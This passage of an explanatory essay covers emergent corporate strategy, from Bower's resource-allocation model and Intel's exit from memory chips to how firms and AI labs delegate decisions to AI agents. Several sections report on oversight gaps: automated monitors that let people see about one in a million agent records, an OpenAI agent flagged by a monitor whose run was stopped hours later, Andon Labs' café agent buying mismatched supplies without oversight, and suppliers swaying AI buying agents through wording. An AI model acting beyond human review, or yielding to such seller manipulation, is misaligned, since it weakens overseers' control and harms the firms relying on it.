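Bower and Gilbert turned the research into advice in a 2007 article for the *Harvard Business Review*. According to a summary by the consultancy Innosight, they suggested that top managers might focus less on the formal strategy and more on how the company allocates resources. Much of the advice would help the committee in the packaging group. Its members should know the track record of the people behind a proposal, which would have exposed the product manager's optimism. They should frame the question from the whole company's point of view, asking what the group wants to make in ten years as well as whether one line pays for itself in four. They should also be able to bypass the normal process when it can't produce the proposal they need.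 But all this takes time, and no committee can treat every proposal this way without doing the divisions' work for them.

### How far the findings reach

Bower's model rests on four projects in one company. Later researchers added cases, but mostly from large American firms. *The process of investing in capabilities*, a dissertation, covers 29 investments in six divisions of a single large corporation. *Strategy Formation and Dynamic Capabilities* (Rothaermel and Fuller, 2025) presents a recent case set in China, but the company is Motorola, which is American. It uses interviews and archives to study tension between directives from headquarters and initiatives from a battery unit in Tianjin, and concludes that the two could fit together if the unit developed its own ability to adapt. *Resource Allocation and Strategy* (2017), the introduction to a journal's special issue, calls it surprising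 that such a basic topic has not been researched more.

Scholars have also tended to choose cases after the outcome was known, because a famous failure or a striking departure from plan makes a better story than a firm whose plan worked. Such cases can show that strategy sometimes forms from below and how it does so, but not how often this happens or how much of a typical firm's direction comes about this way.

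In 2025 Cambridge Judge Business School reported on a larger study, covering 340 diversified, listed American firms between 2001 and 2017. Where headquarters oversaw many dissimilar businesses, it could know too little about each one, which could slow the movement of capital between them. This supports one part of Bower's argument, the gap between what headquarters knows and what the units know. But slow reallocation could keep an old plan in place just as easily as it could let a new strategy form from below.

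Earlier research suggested that firms often misallocate resources, but *Resource Allocation Capability and Routines in Multi-Business Firms* (Maritan and Helfat, 2023) finds that firms can and do use routines to allocate them effectively. Bower's model is compatible with this result. It describes where choices are made and doesn't imply that the people lower down choose badly, and the plant's staff, for example, may have been right about fibre.

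Another criticism concerns control of the structural context, which Bower assigned to top managers. In *Inside Corporate Entrepreneurship*, Lesner (2015) argues that the model has fundamental problems that scholars have not addressed. Based on her case study, she suggests that people promoting a new initiative can alter the context that governs its funding. In the packaging group, the division head might persuade the committee to allow a six-year payback period for products that replace plastic. Her next fibre line would then pass easily, even with the forecast cut by a fifth.

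## How did a production rule take Intel out of memory chips?

The American chip maker Intel largely left its original business, memory chips, without anyone proposing it, whereas every investment in the company Bower studied started with someone's proposal. In the early 1980s, Intel's production managers kept moving factory capacity from memory chips to microprocessors because they followed a rule that favoured whichever product earned more. Its leaders did not decide to leave memory until 1985, when little of the business remained. This is one of the closest cases in management research to an algorithm making strategy, although people applied the rule by hand. Robert Burgelman reconstructed the events in papers from 1991 and 1994, and again in *Strategy Is Destiny* (2002), which draws on twelve years of research inside the company.

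### An order from a calculator company

Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968 to make memory chips that would replace the memory then used in computers. Its most important product was dynamic random access memory (DRAM), a chip that has to be constantly refreshed to hold its data. In *Intel's Fall From Grace*, Rumelt puts Intel's share of the DRAM market in the 1970s at over 80 per cent. *Semiconductor Memory Markets* (Computer History Museum, 2013) contains estimates from that decade for a wider range of memory chips. Intel's estimated sales were $84 million of a $280 million market in 1974 and $110 million of $444 million in 1976, so its share fell from 30 to 25 per cent.

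The microprocessor, a chip that contains a computer's central processing unit, came out of an order from Busicom, a Japanese calculator company. Burgelman says in an interview transcribed by Metacast that the calculator seemed to need about a dozen chips. The Intel engineer Ted Hoff got the number down to four, one of which was in effect a small computer. Busicom bought the rights for $60,000 and later gave them back in return for cheaper chips. Christensen and Donovan (2008) cite Intel's acceptance of this order as a decision that looked merely tactical at the time. According to the Innovation Zen blog post *Strategy and Resource Allocation* (2006), Intel did not consider personal computers as a possible use for the microprocessor.

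In Burgelman's terms, improving DRAM was induced behaviour, because it fitted Intel's current strategy. The microprocessor, which started below the top and fell outside that strategy, was autonomous behaviour. (The term has nothing to do with automation.)

### How the rule worked

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. A factory can start only so many wafers a month, so when it is full, each wafer of memory chips displaces a wafer of another product. Notes from a class Burgelman taught, Project TBD Vault's *EE 292P* (2026), record Intel's rule as "maximize margin per wafer start". The margin is what the chips sell for minus what they cost to make, and when capacity was short, the product with the highest margin per wafer got priority. Every wafer that entered production counted, so a product ranked lower if many of its chips were faulty. Innovation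 Zen describes a monthly meeting at which production managers divided up the capacity.

Suppose a factory can start 1,000 wafers a month, and each costs $600 to process. A memory wafer yields 200 working chips. A processor wafer yields 60, which sell for $35 each, so the margin per processor wafer is $1,500. Customers always want 900 wafers' worth of memory, while orders for processors grow. In each round, the managers fill all orders for the product with the higher margin per wafer and give the remaining capacity to the other.

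| Round | Price of a memory chip | Margin on a memory wafer | Margin on a processor wafer | Wafers for processors | Wafers for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $1,800 | $1,500 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | $9 | $1,200 | $1,500 | 250 | 750 |
| 3 | $7 | $800 | $1,500 | 450 | 550 |
| 4 | $5 | $400 | $1,500 | 700 | 300 |
| 5 | $4 | $200 | $1,500 | 950 | 50 |

By the fifth round, memory has lost 94 per cent of its capacity, although it made a profit in every round and demand for it never fell. Nobody decided to drop it, and each allocation was the most profitable one available. The last allocation brings in $1,435,000 a month, whereas going back to the first would bring in only $330,000.

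The falling price of memory affected the allocation only once, in the second round, when processors overtook memory. If the price had then stayed at $9, memory would still have ended up with 50 wafers, because growing orders for processors caused the later cuts. With a second factory, the firm would have had 1,850 wafers a month, enough to fill every order for both products. Whoever decides how much capacity to build therefore influences the rule's results.

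Intel was often short of capacity in these years. In *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, a history of Intel's manufacturing, Lécuyer (2019) reports that American chip makers could not fill all their orders when demand surged in 1980, 1983 and early 1984. In 1980 Intel sent some of its DRAM customers to Japanese suppliers.

### What Intel's leaders believed

Burgelman says that microprocessors and related chips were already bringing in more revenue than memory by 1981 or 1982. Yet Intel still saw itself as "the DRAM company", in the words of Burgelman's *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (1991). Estimates of its DRAM market share just before the exit are all tiny. Burgelman gives 3 to 4 per cent in the interview, Rumelt gives 2 to 3 per cent for 1984, and FAB's *From memory to microprocessors*, a weaker source, gives about 1 per cent.

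According to Burgelman, Intel kept spending as much on DRAM research as on microprocessor research while it cut DRAM production. This was partly because DRAM was the simpler product and its developers led the company in making the lines on a chip narrower, a skill that Intel regarded as central to its technology. Cadence's *The Great Escape, Part I* cites a common industry saying that a company needed DRAM to drive its manufacturing technology forward. On that view, DRAM research could be worth paying for even if DRAM sold badly.

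Lécuyer finds that Moore, Noyce and Andrew Grove, who later became chief executive, were also slower than most American chip executives to recognise Japan's advantage in manufacturing, and at first attributed Japanese success mainly to subsidies, cheap capital and a closed home market. Some of their managers had seen the advantage sooner. Stanford GSB's (1996) summary of a paper by Burgelman and Grove says the first hints that Intel should leave DRAM came from managers who returned from Japan feeling that people there had looked down on them. Top managers argued about DRAM for several years and, according to Burgelman's *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005), still faced the decision at the end of 1984.

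### Recognising a strategy already under way

Intel's orders collapsed in the autumn of 1984. Grove wrote in his memoir, quoted by SKMurphy (2022), that the backlog "evaporated like spring snow". By his account, he asked Moore in mid-1985 what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that he would get Intel out of memories, and Grove asked why they should not do it themselves. The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0*, quoting Intel's own timeline, dates the announcement of the exit to 10 October 1985. Intel lost $173 million in 1986.

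Burgelman and Grove use the term "strategic recognition" for top managers realising that the basis of their business has changed and acting on that before all the evidence is in. At Intel, this largely meant accepting a pattern that had already formed. Burgelman argues that middle managers had in effect chosen to leave DRAM in 1983 and 1984, and Moore and Grove endorsed the choice afterwards.

The endorsement still made a difference. In a slump, factories have spare capacity and no need to ration it, so the rule could shrink the memory business but probably could not have ended it. Moore and Grove also moved engineers from memory to microprocessors and stopped licensing other companies to make the 386, Intel's newest processor. The licensing decision, which could not have come from calculating margin per wafer, let Intel control the 386's price when demand for personal computers took off.

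### Was it simply Japanese competition?

A simpler explanation is that Japanese manufacturers beat Intel at making memory, and that Intel would have left the market under any rule. Lécuyer shows that in the 1970s typically only 10 to 20 per cent of Intel's chips worked, and its machines ran about a fifth of the time. In 1986 the average yield, or share of working chips, was about 75 per cent in Japan, fifteen percentage points above the American average for similar chips. Japanese companies could therefore cut prices and still make money, and their drastic cuts in 1985 pushed Intel into crisis. Other American companies also left DRAM. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategies to Turn Adversity into Profits*, at one point only Texas Instruments and Micron remained, and it seems unlikely that all the others had used Intel's rule. Grove later said, in a passage quoted by Westside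 Toastmasters, that there was "no viable option".

Intel would probably have left DRAM eventually without the rule. But the rule helps explain why, by the time it did, most of its revenue already came from other products and it had the factories to make them. Rumelt notes that a profitable and growing microprocessor business made the exit easier.

The two explanations also overlap, because Japanese competition lowered the margin on a memory wafer. In the invented factory, suppose 200 working chips represent a yield of 60 per cent. Raising only the memory yield to 75 per cent would give 250 chips and, at $9 each, a margin of $1,650, which would have kept memory ahead of processors for one more round. Market share doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because a company that makes fewer memory chips loses share even if its customers would have stayed.

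Grove and Moore also made a deliberate and painful decision to leave memory chips, as their conversation shows. They could have chosen to rebuild, since they still had the research team, but by then the business had only a few per cent of its market.

Burgelman's account is not independent of Grove's, because the two men taught and wrote together for years. Burgelman says he developed his model at another company and saw how well Intel fitted it when Grove showed a graph of the crossing revenues at a conference in 1989. He began his fieldwork in 1988, three years after the exit, so he had to rely on records and people's memories of the crucial period.

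### How much did the rule decide?

The rule came from people who had a strategy. According to Lécuyer, Moore and Noyce wanted Intel to be first with complex chips, charge high prices for them, and stop making them once rivals had produced cheaper copies. By the early 1980s, rivals had done this with DRAM. The production managers were therefore carrying out their leaders' intention to sell high-margin chips at the expense of their intention to remain a memory company. The exit was emergent because nobody had noticed that these two intentions now conflicted.

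Managers could also argue against the result. Burgelman and Grove write that a company should put the burden of proof on those who want to give up immediate profit for "strategic reasons". A DRAM manager could try to meet that burden, and colleagues could change their minds. If software had allocated the wafers, the result might have been the same, but the DRAM manager would have had to find someone else to persuade.

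The rule governed only factory capacity. People still decided on research, licensing and plant closures, and they protected DRAM research, which made it possible to return to the business later. The case is therefore only partly comparable to an AI agent that controls several kinds of resource at once.

### Would anyone have noticed a mistake?

Burgelman conceded in 1994 that Intel might just have been lucky. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* quotes his observation that Intel's factories could at first switch fairly easily from DRAM to other chips. IBM's choice of an Intel processor for its first personal computer was another piece of luck, at least from the production managers' point of view. Burgelman also suspected that a faster exit might have turned out worse, because the slow one gave Intel time to adjust.

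The same paper tests his theory by simulating a company loosely modelled on Intel. In one set of runs, the company starts with $83 million of assets in an old business, $17 million in a new one and $25 million to spare. It adapts if it allocates its regular funds purely by profitability and releases the spare money to the new business at a moderate rate. It fails if it releases the money much faster or much more slowly, or if it reserves 40 per cent of its regular funds for the old business. The paper concludes that a financial rule is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of change. But the model is built on Burgelman's theory, so it can show what the theory implies but not whether Intel's history supports it.

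If IBM had chosen another company's processor and Intel had run out of orders in 1983, Intel's margin per wafer would have looked excellent until shortly before that. To see the danger, managers would have needed other information, such as how much processor sales depended on a few customers, what it would cost to return to memory, and how much money the companies that stayed in DRAM were making. Anyone who mistook margin per wafer for the strategy itself, an error called surrogation, would have had no reason to look for this information.

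Intel may have made such a mistake with Apple's iPhone. Burgelman believes it missed the chance to supply the phone's chips partly because its finance staff misjudged the margins and worried that cheap phone chips would lower the company's average margin, though he says he has not seen their calculations. If he is right, Intel missed this chance partly because of the same preference for high margins that had moved it into microprocessors in the 1980s.

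## How much discretion do organisations now give AI systems?

Software applying Intel's production rule would have had narrow discretion with large effects. By late 2026, organisations were giving AI systems many kinds of discretion, from how to summarise a report to how to run a café.

### The delegation ladder

Csaszar and colleagues sort this discretion into four tiers, which they call the delegation ladder. They compare it to the career of a human strategist, who starts as an analyst and may become chief executive. The last column of the table applies their tiers to the espresso firm.

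| Tier | Human equivalent | What the AI system does | In the espresso firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational support | Analyst | Gathers and summarises information | Reports last month's auction prices |
| Tactical recommender | Associate | Proposes options within a frame that people set | Suggests three machines to bid for |
| Bounded operator | Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions under explicit limits | Spends €40,000 a quarter on used machines |
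| Strategic executive | Chief executive | Proposes or makes major commitments | Takes the firm out of hotels |

They argue that four conditions determine how fast organisations give AI systems more discretion. The organisation needs feedback often enough to score the system's decisions credibly. It must be able to contain losses through budgets, rules or the ability to reverse decisions. It has to define a good result in a way that doesn't invite gaming. It must also be able to audit the system and say who is responsible for what the system does.

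One view is that AI will enter strategy first where organisations can measure performance, even if the deepest reasoning takes place elsewhere. The precedent offered is algorithmic trading. Once a verified measure showed that programs traded better than people, competition quickly pushed decisions towards them.

Csaszar and colleagues also describe a causal ladder, adapted from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which ranks strategic tasks by the reasoning they require. The lowest level is forecasting what will happen if a trend continues. The next two levels are estimating the effect of a familiar action and estimating the effect of one the firm has never tried. The highest level is working out a new way for a business to succeed, as Sam Walton did with Walmart. A system can rank high on one ladder and low on the other. A pricing program might need only forecasts and still change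 prices without approval, while a language model that helps devise a new business might only give advice.

The delegation ladder is an argument about what sensible organisations will do, so it doesn't show how much discretion they have given AI systems so far. Trading also suits the ladder unusually well, because a trade soon makes or loses money. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in strategy is slower and that the causes of a result are harder to identify.

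### When recurring decisions become strategic

The bounded operator matters most for emergent strategy. Csaszar and colleagues' examples of its work include changing prices when competitors do and moving resources among projects. Such work usually belongs to a single department, but the researchers consider it strategic when it determines how the firm competes or where its resources go at scale.

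Suppose a firm has two projects with annual budgets of €1 million each, and it allows an AI agent to move up to 5 per cent of either project's current budget to the other every month. The older project shows slightly better results, so the agent moves the maximum to it each month. The newer project's budget falls to about €540,000 after a year and about €292,000 after two. Every transfer was within the agent's limit, and a manager could have reversed any of them, but nobody decided to cut the newer project by more than two-thirds.

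Intel's rule would have met the four conditions fairly well. Managers saw margins regularly, each shift of capacity was modest and at first easy to undo, the objective was clear, and identifiable people answered for the results. The conditions are therefore a good guide to whether a firm can safely delegate one allocation, but they don't predict where a long series of allocations will take it. Csaszar and colleagues could reply that margin per wafer was too narrow a definition of success, though this would have been much harder to see in 1982.

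### Contracts, cafés and shops

The number of agents a firm uses is a poor measure of what those agents may decide. A retailer with one agent that sets every price would have delegated far more of its strategy than a bank with thousands of agents that draft letters for staff to approve.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, the set of decisions it may make, from its autonomy, how independently it makes them in practice. If an agent may set all of a shop's prices but a manager checks each change, it has wide authority but little autonomy. In this scheme, people own the goal at every level of autonomy, but at the higher levels the agent interprets the goal, breaks it into smaller ones and decides what work to do.

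They also tested autonomy in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which the firms in a supply chain order stock from one another. More autonomy helped firms far from the final customer and harmed those close to it, and autonomy was only weakly linked to costs overall. This simulated result suggests that firms may not always gain from more discretion.

Trumpler and colleagues report that the company Pactum AI automates a large "tail" of supplier negotiations for clients such as Walmart. The tail usually means the many small contracts that buyers have little time to negotiate one by one. Together, these contracts affect which suppliers a retailer keeps and on what terms.

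Agents have wider powers in two experiments by Andon Labs, a Silicon Valley start-up. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes Mona, which runs a small café in Stockholm, and Luna, which runs a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs gave them loosely defined goals and no human oversight. The agents set prices, choose stock, deal with suppliers, and interview and hire staff. Luna's shop took more than $1,000 in its first four days.

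Both agents also made poor commercial decisions. Mona, for example, bought large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed. Duet, who works on AI at the World Economic Forum, attributes the failures largely to unclear boundaries and weak oversight. She proposes a written record of what an agent may do, in which circumstances and under whose supervision. Such a record could have capped Mona's spending, but Mona could still have bought the wrong ingredients. The experiments show that an agent can hold a shop manager's powers, but not that ordinary firms grant them, since Andon Labs set out to learn what would happen rather than to make a profit.

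### Who does the work in AI laboratories?

The laboratories that build AI have probably delegated the most, because they can use their newest models before releasing them and much of their work consists of writing and running software. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and they want governments to set a minimum standard for what laboratories disclose. They define "handoff" as the gradual delegation of AI research and development to a company's own agents, which is complete when no person takes part. They look separately at the delegation of carrying out the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

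Agents have taken over much of the execution. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase. This figure alone is weak evidence of discretion, because a programmer can specify exactly what the code must do and leave only the writing to Claude.

In September Anthropic published a more informative index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its scale, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in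 August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finished research tasks without help in October 2026. Agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, the long computation that produces a model, but in only 25 per cent of assignments to write the software that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the overall improvement may come from people delegating different tasks.

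OpenAI also estimates that its agents run for a total of 5.7 working days per researcher each day. The total counts running time, and most researchers run several agents at once, so it doesn't mean the agents accomplish nearly six times as much as the researchers.

### Who reviews the work?

AI systems also do most of the routine safety monitoring of other AI systems. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. According to Mint, this monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor reviews records of completed work and flags about 100,000 a week, about 50 of which go to people.

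Pistillo and colleagues use these numbers to estimate what share of agents' records people see. The second monitor flags one or two records in every thousand, so Anthropic's agents must produce between 50 million and 100 million records a week. If people look at 50 of them, they see between one in a million and one in two million. OpenAI's figures imply that people see a larger share of its coding agents' records, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

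People look at more of the agents' work than the figures suggest, because the figures count only dedicated safety reviews and the researchers who assign tasks also look at the results. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which implies that people were reading code. This doesn't show how carefully they read it, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a company's admission that teams may accept changes they don't fully understand.

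Review also takes time, and an agent can keep acting in the meantime. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

### Who chooses the direction?

Pistillo and colleagues divide decision-making into direction-setting and authorisation. Direction-setting means choosing which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model. They find that decision-making is the least delegated function and that people still set the broad direction and approve the most consequential steps.

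Their opening summary, by contrast, states that companies are increasingly handing important decisions, including safety assessments and deployment, to agents. Its evidence is Claude's 26 per cent, but under Anthropic's definition people still supervise and approve the work that Claude leads. The figure measures autonomy within tasks, not authority to decide whether to release a model. The summary also states that companies expect to have no people left in the process by 2027 or 2028, but OpenAI's published target is to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

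OpenAI's own description supports the more cautious finding. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company states that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

Agents seem to be gaining discretion at lower levels. In one Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues describe, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the overall direction. According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. He still chose what to pursue, but Codex had helped shape his options.

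Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, reports that public information on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Anthropic derives its index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also concedes that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

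The most extensive outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

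An average can also hide which work AI has discretion over. If a laboratory has four equal lines of research and AI leads a quarter of the total work, AI may lead a quarter of each line or all of one. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

The laboratories also have a strong reason to delegate further, whether or not they meet Csaszar and colleagues' four conditions. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. If the waiting disappeared and nothing else changed, each session would take a fifth as long. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues note that it hasn't said which ones. (Approval may also fall short of real control if people accept whatever an agent proposes.)

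Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose how much computing power their agents can commit to experiments without asking anyone, which would be the most useful figure for understanding a laboratory's strategy. Anthropic has reported that, during one week in July 2026, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. These figures do not show how much of the allocation people chose and how much agents chose.

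## What does a person who approves AI proposals still decide?

A firm can require a manager to approve everything an AI agent proposes and still leave most of the choosing to the agent. How much the manager decides depends on how often she knows enough to prefer something else. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) analyzed this for human subordinates in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

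### Formal and real authority

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects on her behalf. (In economics an agent is anyone who acts for someone else.) At first all projects look alike, and some would do serious damage, so neither will pick one blindly. Both then investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e.

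If the principal is informed, which happens with probability E, she takes the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. The agent is informed with probability e. If only he is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because she expects it to be better for her than doing nothing. The agent therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

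How much this costs her depends on how often her preferences and the agent's agree. Suppose her favourite project would earn her B, and the agent's favourite would earn her αB on average. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that she and the agent prefer the same one. Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. The table sets B at €100,000.

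| | E = 0.6, e = 0.7 | E = 0.05, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal makes her own choice | 60% | 5% |
| Principal accepts the agent's choice | 28% | about 90% |
| Nothing happens | 12% | about 5% |
| Her expected gain if α = 0.9 | €85,200 | €86,200 |
| Her expected gain if α = 0.3 | €68,400 | €32,100 |

The principal does slightly better in the second case when her preferences closely match the agent's, even though she makes her own choice only one time in twenty. The agent rarely comes back with nothing, and what he likes usually suits her too. If their preferences match poorly, the same loss of control cuts her gain by more than half.

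The principal also chooses how hard to investigate. Becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B to her. With α at 0.9, that is €37,000 if e is 0.7 and €14,500 if e is 0.95. A manager with a capable and trusted subordinate therefore has good reason to check less, and real authority moves to the subordinate without any change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency have a similar effect, and an AI agent that submits many proposals quickly could cause both.

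In the model, a human subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding projects, which gives the boss a reason not to overrule him. An AI agent's search presumably doesn't depend on whether it will be overruled, so the boss has less reason to hold back.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating a decision with keeping it and asking for advice. An adviser who wants something slightly different from the boss has a reason to distort his report, and a boss who knows this can't take the report at face value, so useful information is lost. Dessein finds that a boss should delegate to a better-informed agent unless their interests conflict too much relative to her own uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

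An approval step could therefore do more harm than good. But the argument assumes an adviser who slants his reports, and it is unclear how much AI systems do this. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* adds that an expert who may decide alone will investigate what is best for himself, but that having to advise someone else sometimes leads him to gather information equally useful to them both.

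These models consider one decision at a time. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms very often delegate purchasing, manufacturing and short-term investment, which mostly affect a single division, and keep long-term investment and advertising at the centre. Yet the espresso firm entered the rental business partly through purchasing decisions. In the second column of the table, with α at 0.9, about 9 per cent of all decisions differ from what the principal would have chosen. Whether they all differ in the same direction matters a great deal for the firm's strategy.

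### Why a shared lean does not average out

Suppose a company has 1,000 branches, and each buys either a small or a large espresso machine. The two are equally good for the business, so unbiased buyers would choose small ones half the time. Real buyers have leanings, which we can assume are typically about 10 percentage points, in either direction, and independent of one another. The average lean then shrinks with the square root of the number of buyers, to 10/√1,000, or about 0.3 points. The leanings therefore barely change the company's overall mix of machines, even if some branches buy oddly.

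Now suppose that copies of one AI model do all the buying, and the model leans 10 percentage points towards small machines. Random variation between its answers still averages out, but the lean doesn't, because every copy has it. The company ends up with about 600 small machines instead of 500, and the share would still be about 60 per cent if it had a million branches.

Managers' leanings are seldom fully independent either. If the correlation between any two buyers' leanings is ρ, the average lean across 1,000 buyers is typically about 10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/1,000) points. With ρ at 0.25, it is about 5 points, and hiring more buyers barely reduces it. Buyers may share a lean because they took the same course, read the same consultants or work for the same bonus. For example, the packaging group's four-year payback rule pushed every proposal towards quick returns.

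People also share some errors of judgement with language models. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested models for five decision biases already established in people, using a standard problem in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. They suggest giving models structured, rule-based instructions to curb such biases, though they tested older models such as GPT-4.

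The difference between 1,000 managers and one model is therefore a matter of degree. It is probably largest where managers have different backgrounds and local knowledge, and smallest where head office already makes them think alike. A shared bias also has an advantage, because a firm that finds one can try to correct it in one place instead of having to persuade each of 1,000 managers.

### Evidence of leanings in AI advice

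Correcting a model's lean in one place works only if the model responds to the correction. Park (2026) tested this in *Behavioural feasible set* with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must choose between monitoring it while production continues and halting production to find the source. In each dilemma, one option fits the values that AI companies typically train into their models, such as safety and honesty, and the other serves a legitimate business aim.

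Park gave each dilemma to four models, 50 times each in neutral terms and then another 50 times under each of three pressures: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and strong competition. A reversal meant that a model favoured the value-consistent option in neutral terms but mostly chose the other option under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the value-consistent option | Reversals under pressure |
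|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before the training that instils such values | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty. On harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in 78 per cent of cases and Claude in 11 per cent, so a firm's choice of supplier can affect the advice it gets.

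In a second test, the two versions of Llama ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. Llama put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time before the training and 28 per cent afterwards, while first places for customers rose from 8 to 42 per cent. Training mostly changed which groups Llama favoured, and the weights it gave the five groups stayed almost as unequal as before (their total distance from equal weighting fell only from 0.316 to 0.300).

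Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but the experiment can't show this because it used deliberately simple prompts and small models. The untrained Llama may also have been easy to reverse because its preferences were very weak. Even in the dilemmas where it favoured the value-consistent option, it chose that option only 58 per cent of the time on average. The experiment also didn't test managers, many of whom would halt production at a contaminated food plant too, and a firm might be glad of an adviser that doesn't compromise on safety when money is short.

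The paper's measure of how firmly a model holds a position is still useful. If a model picks an option with probability p in neutral conditions, bringing it to even odds requires a shift of at least −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), in a standard measure of the distance between probabilities. The shift is 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99. The trained Llama's choice reversed in two of the four dilemmas that required a shift below 0.3, and in none of the nine that required more than 1.0. A firm can estimate p by asking the model the same question 50 times before relying on its answer.

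AI models' strategic advice also shows a more general bias towards whatever is fashionable. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. The researchers ran about 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model had to choose between two responses to a common tension, such as whether to pursue long-term or short-term growth, or whether to automate jobs or use technology to support the people who do them. The models usually favoured the same answer, and in many cases rewording the question or asking for pros and cons made little difference.

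The researchers called this "trendslop" and traced it to the good or bad associations that certain business terms have in training text. *Mean Articulation Machines* offers a similar explanation, that language models are sensitive to how often things occur in their training text. If models from different companies share a preference for this reason, consulting several of them won't remove it. However, human consultants also follow fashions, and some of the clustering could be reasonable, because a question with few details about the firm may deserve the same answer every time.

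Other tests gave mixed results on how easily a firm can shift a model's leanings. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models kept their characteristic biases in strategic games even when the researchers assigned them personalities. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that answers depended strongly on the company culture in the prompt. Agreement that social responsibility and profit are compatible was highest with a family-like culture and lowest with a competitive, results-driven one. A firm would have to test whether it can shift the particular leaning it is worried about.

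Purchasing adds the risk that sellers learn a model's biases and exploit them. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) had three models recommend products when a well-known brand and an invented one had identical specifications. The known brand dominated when the descriptions were neutral. Citing clinical trials or satisfied users in the invented brand's description overcame this advantage 50 to 73 per cent of the time, while scarcity claims and other sales pressure did so only about 10 to 13 per cent of the time. The study tested product recommendations, not company purchases, but a supplier that found the right wording could influence every copy of a buying agent at once, whereas it would have to persuade 1,000 human buyers separately.

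### Do people catch poor recommendations?

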